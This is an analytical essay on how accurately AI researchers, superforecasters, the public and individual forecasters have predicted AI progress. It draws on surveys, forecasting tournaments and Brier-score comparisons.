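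If research experience improved forecasts of AGI, more experienced researchers might give different dates from less experienced ones. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They compared groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a moderate difference. But researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. This difference seems more likely to reflect general attitudes to technology than something relevant they learned in their education.

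Researchers' forecasts about their own profession also look doubtful. In 2023, they expected an AI researcher's job to be fully automated later than a surgeon's. When AI Impacts asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. Three years later, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* finds that leading companies are close to handing the execution of AI research entirely to AI, including most of the coding. People still choose much of what to work on, so the forecast could prove right. But researchers may have given too much weight to how hard the job feels, because they know it better than any other.

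Other surveys have focused on people who work specifically on AGI. In *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI would pass the Turing test, which means being mistaken for a human in conversation.

The wider field had been much more doubtful. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference that many prominent AI researchers attended. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. That standard is harder to meet than the Turing test, so comparing the two polls may exaggerate the disagreement.

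Müller and Bostrom made a fairer comparison in 2012 and 2013 by asking several groups the same questions. They also used the term HLMI, but for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. People from AGI conferences gave this a 50% chance by 2040. The most-cited AI researchers gave it a 50% chance by 2050, though only 29 of the 100 contacted replied.

The AGI specialists expected human-level AI about ten years sooner than the field's leading figures. They may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to choose the subject. If AGI arrives in the next few years, both groups' predictions will have been too late, but the specialists' will have been closer. A closer date still wouldn't show that they understood how AGI would happen. Most respondents to the 2009 survey thought that systems combining several techniques were more promising than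 any single one, but the leading models since then have relied mainly on neural networks.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI, the subject they know best, had come. Suppose someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks it covered a quarter of the distance to human ability in that time. At the same pace, the whole distance would take 20 years. When Grace and colleagues made this calculation for each respondent in 2023, they found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is fairly close to the 24 years that researchers gave when asked directly about HLMI, and far below the 93 years they gave for full automation of labour.

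This agreement makes the HLMI forecast a little more believable than the one for full automation, but it isn't strong support. The calculation assumes a steady pace, while 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said it had moved faster in the first half. The 19 years are therefore probably too long for the typical area. But HLMI requires AI to do every task, so it can't arrive until the slowest area it needs is ready, which may take far longer than the typical one. These two errors have opposite effects and might cancel out only by luck. A respondent's optimism could also affect both of their answers.

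One advantage of the method is that it draws on researchers' experience. A speech researcher has seen speech recognition improve but has never seen anyone build HLMI. The researcher still has to judge how far the technology is from human ability, though, and in 2022 researchers misjudged that distance for several tasks that language models would soon be able to do.

### What would show that experience helps

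These surveys can't show whether research experience makes forecasts more accurate, because published comparisons by seniority and field cover only what people predicted. Testing this would require recording each person's forecasts with their years of experience and field, then calculating Brier scores as the forecast dates pass. If people with ten years of experience scored better than new doctoral students on the same questions, that would be some initial evidence that experience helps.

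A stronger test would compare specialists' forecasts inside and outside their own areas. For example, robotics researchers and language researchers could each forecast progress in both fields. If each group did better on its own subject, the forecasters' general intelligence or optimism couldn't easily explain the result. The questions should include tasks that turn out easier than people expect and tasks that turn out harder. Otherwise, the most optimistic group will seem the most knowledgeable when progress is fast.

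The forecasts should also cover different lengths of time. Researchers might beat outsiders at one year, because they know which experiments are under way, but lose that advantage at ten years. Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether they revise their forecasts in the right direction when they get new evidence. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the anonymised answers are public. If those answers still link each forecast to the respondent's field and experience, someone could start by scoring the forecasts about tasks that AI has already done.

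## How researchers, trained forecasters and the public compare on the same questions

Surveys of AI researchers can't show whether superforecasters or laypeople would have forecast better, because that requires asking all three groups the same questions at the same time. A few projects have done this since 2021, and the answers to some of their questions are now known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

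The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and some about human extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups discussed the threats to humanity for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and that neither changed the other's mind much.

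The answers to 38 of the questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four tests of AI. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

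| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one view over another. For the Olympiad it is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Suppose an outsider in 2022 thought the experts and the superforecasters were equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. After the gold medal, she should have thought the experts 3.7 times as likely to have it, or 79% against 21%.

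The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters but still forecast poorly. On the Olympiad question, their Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the evidence is much weaker than that because the four outcomes aren't independent. Better language models raise scores on all of these tests, so someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on all four for the same reason.

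The tournament also had few AI specialists, and only five of them answered its question about when AGI would arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which uses the tournament's forecasts of computing and spending, combines the AI specialists with other experts because so few specialists had answered. Two or three unusually well-informed people could therefore have produced much of the experts' lead.

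The lead disappeared across the full set of 38 questions, where the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the questions seem to have been about subjects other than AI, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so this result is weak evidence about who forecasts AI better.

AI experts may have forecast AI better than superforecasters because they were more optimistic about technology, which helps whenever it advances quickly, rather than because they knew more about its future. Climate experts also expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to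 remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

Individuals in both groups were also less accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. But predicting no change would have been a terrible way to forecast AI test scores. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It was slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

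Laypeople did far worse than either group. The institute questioned a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Ranked by accuracy among 100 participants, a typical member of the public would be about third from the bottom. This comparison also covers all subjects, so the gap on AI alone could be larger or smaller.

### Steinhardt's contest

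Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had started a smaller comparison the year before. In August 2021 he paid for forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do on four tests, including MATH and MMLU, on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a prediction platform. They predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the record by then was 50.3%.

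Part of their overconfidence may have come from the software. One forecaster commented below *AI forecasting one year in* that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. He thought there was a 40% chance a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but was fairly sure his MATH forecast would still have been too low.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) writes that he and the other AI experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. He therefore published his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later, the highest score on MATH was 69.6%, very slightly below his median forecast, and the highest score on MMLU was somewhat above his median forecast for that test. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, did about as well as he did. He ranked the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament next, then its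 superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters last.

The tournament had asked about scores in 2024, which were not yet known in 2023, so Steinhardt compared its participants' forecasts with the latest one from Metaculus. The superforecasters had named an MMLU score that they thought AI had a 5% chance of beating by 2024. The Metaculus forecast now put that chance at 50%, and at 30% for the equivalent score named by the AI experts. The results that the Forecasting Research Institute later published also put the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters.

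Sarma and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The researchers' improvement is less certain than this suggests. For the first year, Steinhardt was recalling what experts had said in hallway conversations, whereas the second year's forecasts were written probabilities from different people, who had a small reward for being right. Steinhardt thinks that effort may explain the change, or that experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be correct. If he is right, a researcher's remark to a journalist deserves less trust than the same researcher's considered forecast.

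The AI experts' advantage may have come from hearing about new results sooner. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. They had missed the news that Google's Minerva model had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. One person who took part in both competitions declined to forecast MMLU at all because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

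Knowing the latest results gives forecasters an advantage, but only until others learn them, and it doesn't require insight into how AI will develop. The superforecasters raised their forecasts for the MATH benchmark considerably by the final round. A generalist who read the research as it came out could have avoided much of the error.

Steinhardt's own forecasts suggest that AI expertise and forecasting skill work well together. His median for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the AI experts' 80%, but he allowed more for unexpectedly high scores. Metaculus gave a 7% chance that AI would score above his 95th percentile, close to the ideal 5%, and a 15% chance that it would score above the experts' 95th percentile. He attributes the difference to having practised calibration. He was only one person forecasting two tests, so this is weak evidence.

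### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A proper comparison needs to include more AI specialists, ask more questions about AI and follow the same people over several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel meant to do all three. The panel began in June 2025 and answers five or six questions a month, and its organisers plan to run it for at least three years. By November 2025 it had responses from 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most questions have detailed rules for deciding the answer, and more accurate forecasters earn more money.

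Few of the panel's questions have reached their deadlines, so the results so far mostly show what people expect. Experts expect faster progress in AI than the public does. The median expert expected AI to help with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expected 10%. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days each, experts expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030 and the public expected 50%. The record was 19% when they answered and had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rise that the public expected by 2030 had therefore happened within a few months.

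Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress. Forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed even less from one another, and the gaps were rarely statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that building AI teaches people something about its future that others can't learn, since that knowledge should make computer scientists and engineers forecast differently from economists. Computer scientists and engineers may still turn out to be more accurate, because groups with the same median forecast can differ in how often their members are badly wrong.

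The panel includes few of the people most likely to have private information. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts Murphy and colleagues most wanted to hear from, but only 8% of those who answered. The organisers gave the laboratory staff's answers extra weight, which made little difference to the results. But weighting can't show how the staff who didn't answer would have responded, and those with the most valuable private information may be the least free to forecast.

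The public sample is unusual too. Most of its members had taken part in the institute's earlier projects, some of which took several weeks of effort. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample matched the American population in age, sex, race, income, education and party. But weighting can't correct for choosing people who are willing to spend half an hour a month forecasting AI. They have probably thought about the questions more than most Americans, so their forecasts may not represent the wider public's. However, Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had forecast well in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those who had forecast badly.

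The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported the panel's most widely quoted result, announcing that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030. Gizmodo and others repeated the figure. Panelists were given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest match, so their answers were predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. After readers on an online forum pointed this out, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

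A predicted share can differ greatly from a probability. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 10% likely might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share would then be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. Other experts probably misread the question and gave a probability, as at least one superforecaster later said he had. Nobody can now tell how likely the panel thought rapid progress was, so the 23% can't be used to measure how far experts disagree with the heads of AI companies.

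### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, the organisers of the LEAP panel asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Answers were similar across the different groups of experts, the superforecasters and the public.

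One of the six was the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used in 2012 as their example of a discovery whose date nobody could predict. On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the panel answered, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

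Whether the panel's forecasts and the superforecaster Dan Mayland's count as right depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute's decision and on whether mathematicians consider AI's part in the proof essential. Mathematicians should readily consider it essential, since Alpöge says that he guided the approach until Claude moved far ahead of him near the end.

Timing is the harder condition. Many panelists thought the institute's two-year wait made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible, whatever AI achieved, and for this proof the wait lasts until late 2028 at the earliest. But the wait applies to the prize, and the panel's rules require only a credible report from the institute that someone has found a solution, which it could give without awarding anything. If it does so by the end of 2027, a forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.81. If it doesn't, the question will resolve to "no" and the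 same forecast will score 0.01, even though AI will have proved the Riemann hypothesis a year earlier.

The official score will therefore be a poor measure of how well people foresaw the event. Some panelists may have given 10% because they expected AI to take decades, and others because they expected the institute to be slow. Both groups will receive the same score, even though their reasons imply very different views of AI.

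In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind, without requiring an institute to approve the solution. The researchers gave it an even chance only around the middle of the century, which was more than twenty years too late, and the approval requirement can't explain that error. The panel's experts gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies an even chance in the late 2030s. Specialists' estimates had moved much earlier in two years, although the two surveys asked different people, but they were still too late.

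Forecasters on Metaculus did no better on a stricter version of the question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In mid-2026, a few months before Alpöge's announcement, the median forecast of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's guidance may mean that the proof doesn't qualify. In late 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). That forecast is about whether AI or human mathematicians will solve the next problem, regardless of when, which may be why it was so much higher than the panel's 10%.

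The proof doesn't show that any group forecast better than the others, because they all gave the same forecast. The differences between individuals are much clearer. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. If the institute confirms the proof by then, everyone in the first quarter will score 0.25 or better and everyone in the second 0.81 or worse. Someone looking for a good forecast had more to gain from choosing well among individual experts than from choosing a particular kind of expert. Across the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and their uncertainty about their own answers accounts for the rest.

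In their written reasons, experts who gave low probabilities often relied on the low base rate that Mayland had moved away from. Some argued that language models can't produce the deep new ideas the Millennium Problems need, and that AI would require an entirely new design. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. A mathematician said that talented teenagers at the Olympiad have an afternoon to apply known techniques, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium Problem without solving it.

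Those who gave high probabilities tended to expect that better language models, working with mathematicians and tools such as Lean, would be enough, which is roughly how the proof came about. But many of them, like Mayland, relied on Demis Hassabis's statement about Google DeepMind's progress, which turned out to concern the equations of fluid flow, while the proof came from another company and solved a different problem. They judged the mechanism well and had some luck with the timing. The sceptics who said that language models could never do it made a clear mistake, while those who relied on base rates made a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

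### The 2026 forecasts of AGI and METR's time horizon

In April and May 2026, the panel answered questions about AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what human labour costs. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen, assuming it did. They also forecast METR's time horizon, this time for an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

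| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts' median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the year by which they think AGI is more likely than not is about 2057. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5/0.8), and the experts' conditional probabilities were 50% for 2050 or earlier and 75% for 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so their date would also be later than their conditional median of 2047.

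In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much more doubtful than the AI specialists. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the few AI specialists who answered gave 9%. By 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. The 2022 and 2026 results use different definitions and come from mostly different people, but superforecasters are no longer the group that expects AI to advance more slowly.

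Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than experts or the public. In both 2025 and 2026, the panel rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved in nine months. These ratings are matters of opinion that can never be scored, so they can't show whether the superforecasters moved closer to the truth.

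The forecasts of the time horizon could be checked much sooner. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and all three groups made nearly the same forecast, expecting it to reach about 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was close to the experts' and superforecasters' medians and above the public's, with more than seven months of the year left, so all three groups had expected slower progress than actually occurred.

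The longer forecasts don't fit well with the shorter ones. Experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, which is slightly more than one doubling. Growing from 3.4 to 8 hours is also slightly more than one doubling, yet they expected it to take until 2030. Superforecasters expected it to take about two years, and the public more than ten. A shortage of computing power or suitable training data could slow growth, but METR had found the 50% horizon doubling about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May would reach 8 hours by about November 2026. Even at the slowest of METR's three rates, it would do so in early 2027.

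People may extend a trend for a few months and then fall back on a general feeling that things take years. AI researchers seem to have done something similar when they said in successive surveys that the same task was still the same number of years away. If so, starting from measured rates, as superforecasters tend to do, gives them a modest advantage over experts on this question and a large one over the public. If AI reached an 8-hour horizon before 2028, all three groups' median forecasts would be too late, but the superforecasters' would be the closest.

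### Which differences are established

The best-supported difference is between laypeople and everyone else. The tournament's public sample was far less accurate than its participants, and Tetlock had found a similarly large gap between undergraduates and experts in politics. The evidence on AI is thinner. Members of the public on the panel expected slower progress than the experts did on most questions, and fast progress has made the public's forecasts look worse. But laypeople did exactly as well as the specialists on the Millennium Problem question, and were only slightly further off on the 2026 time horizon.

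It is also fairly clear that both AI specialists and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests between 2022 and 2025. Their errors were too large, and too consistently in one direction, to blame on a single unlucky question. They won't necessarily underestimate the next few years too, since both groups have been raising their forecasts.

Nobody has established that AI specialists forecast AI better than superforecasters do. The specialists gave higher probabilities to what actually happened on all four of the tournament's AI tests. If each group had an even chance of doing better on each test, and the tests were independent, the specialists would do better on all four about 6% of the time, but the tests were not independent. Steinhardt's ranking adds little evidence because it used forecasts by the same people about two of the same tests. The Forecasting Research Institute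 tested the difference between the groups only across all subjects combined, and found no significant difference. The superforecasters may turn out to be more accurate on the panel's time-horizon question.

No one has shown that technical training gives an advantage over other kinds of expertise. Computer scientists and economists on the panel make similar forecasts, and the organisers will need many more resolved questions before they can say who is more accurate. Some of those questions have deadlines at the end of 2027. The results will be most informative where the groups disagreed, so the question about the Riemann hypothesis will be less informative than one about working hours, for which the experts' forecast was 18% and the public's was 10%.

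## Whether success on near-term questions carries over to AGI

Even if the panel shows which group forecasts AI best over two or three years, someone will still have to argue that the winners are also the best judges of AGI. People already make this argument about individuals. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay describing how AI might develop over the next five years. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and led the writing of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI agents soon become capable of taking control from humanity. When Scott Alexander introduced that scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he recalled the earlier essay and wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", though he then listed some exceptions. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, told Kokotajlo that she found parts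 of the new scenario implausible, but that the record of the old one made her nervous.

### When a correct forecast is evidence about AGI

Suppose an outsider thinks two views equally likely, one that AGI will arrive by 2030 and the other that it will take until at least 2050. AI then gets a high score on a difficult new test. If people who hold the first view had given this a 60% chance and people who hold the second had given it 30%, the odds on the first view should double, raising its probability from 50% to 67%. If AI had failed the test, that probability should have fallen to about 36%. But if both sides had given the high score a 60% chance, the result would favour neither view, however well everyone predicted it.

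People who disagree about when AGI will come may well agree about test scores. Some who expect it late think scores will rise slowly, but others expect scores to rise quickly and think they reveal little about progress towards AGI. Rising scores alone can't settle this second kind of disagreement. Epoch AI points to one between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a company founder who has argued that AGI is decades away.

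AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and they tried to find a question that would separate their views. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that in late 2021, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%. AI met that deadline, so the odds on Yudkowsky's view should double. If AI had failed, the odds on Christiano's view would have risen by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

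Christiano first wrote that people who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if AI won gold. After a commenter objected, he agreed that it would be reasonable to change those weights very little, since neither man had thought carefully about the question. He also thought the bet mainly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He expected other questions to reveal more about their deeper disagreements, but the two men couldn't find one on which their forecasts differed.

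He did write that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. A surprising result can therefore be good evidence that AGI is closer, even if it is weak evidence about whom to trust.

### The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in its 2022 tournament on 38 short-run questions with known answers to the probabilities they had given for various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants held no distinctive view of these risks.

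Short-run skill could still help with long-run questions. Nobody knows yet whose long-run forecasts are right, so the institute could only compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run beliefs. Those beliefs were about risk rather than the date of AGI, and most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. With so few questions, the scores are also a rough measure of skill, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. But accurate forecasters should have leaned towards one side if they understood the long run much better, and they didn't lean towards either.

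A survey by the website AI Digest comes closer to testing the link for AGI. It asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
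| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores, but according to Epoch AI's analysis, they were about as accurate as the other respondents. The early group's average accuracy score was −0.014 and the later group's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. The results in the table help explain the similar accuracy. Scores on two tests were well above the median forecast, one was below it, and two were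 almost exactly on it, so neither high nor low forecasts were consistently more accurate.

The survey compared a fairly narrow range of views, though. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and another 40% expected it by 2040. Few people who think AGI is a century away took part, and they might have done much worse or much better.

The respondents' biggest error was underestimating the companies' revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an old figure for OpenAI and so gave the starting revenue as $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most about $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, and revenue grew about 4.8 times.

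Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench contained it, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. The respondents were thus slightly too cautious about test scores and much too confident about revenue, even though both forecasts covered the same year and industry. If accuracy doesn't carry over from test scores to revenue within twelve months, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to AGI, especially when AGI is defined economically.

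### Four forecasters' records

Averages could hide a few people who forecast better than others. Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra take seriously the possibility of very powerful AI within a few years, while Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are well-known sceptics. All four have made dated predictions and later graded them.

In his 2021 essay, published more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies would spend over $100 million on training and earn it back in 2023. He also predicted that by 2025 they would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer before answering, and that AI assistants would take off in 2026. Collier judged all of these predictions broadly right. Kokotajlo told her that he had asked what the obvious next step would be after each technology, and that he was lucky with the exact years.

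He also made some clear mistakes. He expected AI propaganda to become so pervasive that political groups would use separate versions of the internet, and he now says he was probably wrong. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He was right that useful AI agents would appear in 2025, but he thought companies would create them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies instead trained them on coding, mathematics and web research, and he calls his prediction about the training "totally wrong".

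When asked how much this record should make people trust AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The old essay covered the steps from programs that predict text to chatbots, to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. AI 2027 adds large teams of agents, models that keep learning, new designs and a rapid acceleration of AI research. His success with the earlier steps is some evidence that he reasons well about what companies will do next, but weaker evidence that the later ones will happen at all.

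His group now grades AI 2027 as well. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed the scenario had predicted. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. Kokotajlo uses this speed to adjust his forecasts. At 75%, AI would become an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using to write code. This correction is sensible if the scenario is right about what comes next, but it will be too small if progress needs a step that the scenario leaves out.

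Cotra has a good short-term record. She came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she chose five kinds of task and, for each, named one thing she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten forecasts should come true (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2).

According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by mid-August AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple story game. Cotra also thought it had met one of the harder forecasts in spirit, because it was proving theorems good enough for a leading journal, though perhaps not writing them up well enough. It was far from being able to organise a wedding. She concluded that AI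 was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

She doesn't think this should automatically raise her probabilities for much bigger changes, such as AI becoming more valuable to an AI company than its whole technical staff. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which are also the easiest for AI. Her reasoning also counts against trusting her on AGI because she predicted these tasks well.

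Brooks published his predictions about robots, AI, driverless cars and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he says they held up well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic. He also says he nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but decided not to because he realised he knew nothing about pricing it. That decision was wise, and it shows that a forecaster's record depends on which questions he chooses to answer.

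Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. For example, he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 they were below 8.5%, so he was right, but he would have been just as right if the true date were 2060. He admits that even 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic". Successes like this are good evidence against promises of faster change, but they don't show that he knows when the change will come.

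He also has to decide what counts as a driverless taxi service. He predicted that no major American city would have one that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to run such services already. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he argues that services like Waymo's aren't what companies had promised, because people can give the cars instructions remotely. But he agrees to count cars that get remote help when he checks his prediction that driverless taxis won't reach 50 large cities before 2028. Each choice is defensible, but a neutral judge would probably have applied one standard to both.

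Marcus has the highest success rate of the four. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* (Marcus), he says that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. One was that AGI would not arrive that year. This was a reasonable reply to Elon Musk's forecast for 2025 and counts in Marcus's favour against him, but it is very weak evidence for Marcus's view over that of most people who expect AGI soon. Someone who expects it in the mid-2030s might have given it a 2% chance of arriving in 2025, and someone who expects it next century 0.1%. When 2025 passed without AGI, the odds of the later date against the earlier one should have risen by a factor of 0.999/0.98, or about 1.02. Marcus has made the same prediction for 2026 and 2027, and being right again would help him more against anyone who was confident of AGI by 2027.

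Forecasters can improve their success rate by choosing safer questions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Nobody can tell whether this record shows less skill than getting 16 out of 17 right without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

### How luck produces impressive records

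Forecasters usually become known because one of their predictions came true. Suppose 400 people each answer eight yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right, so on average about 1.6 of them will have a perfect record. Journalists are likely to interview those one or two people and ignore the rest.

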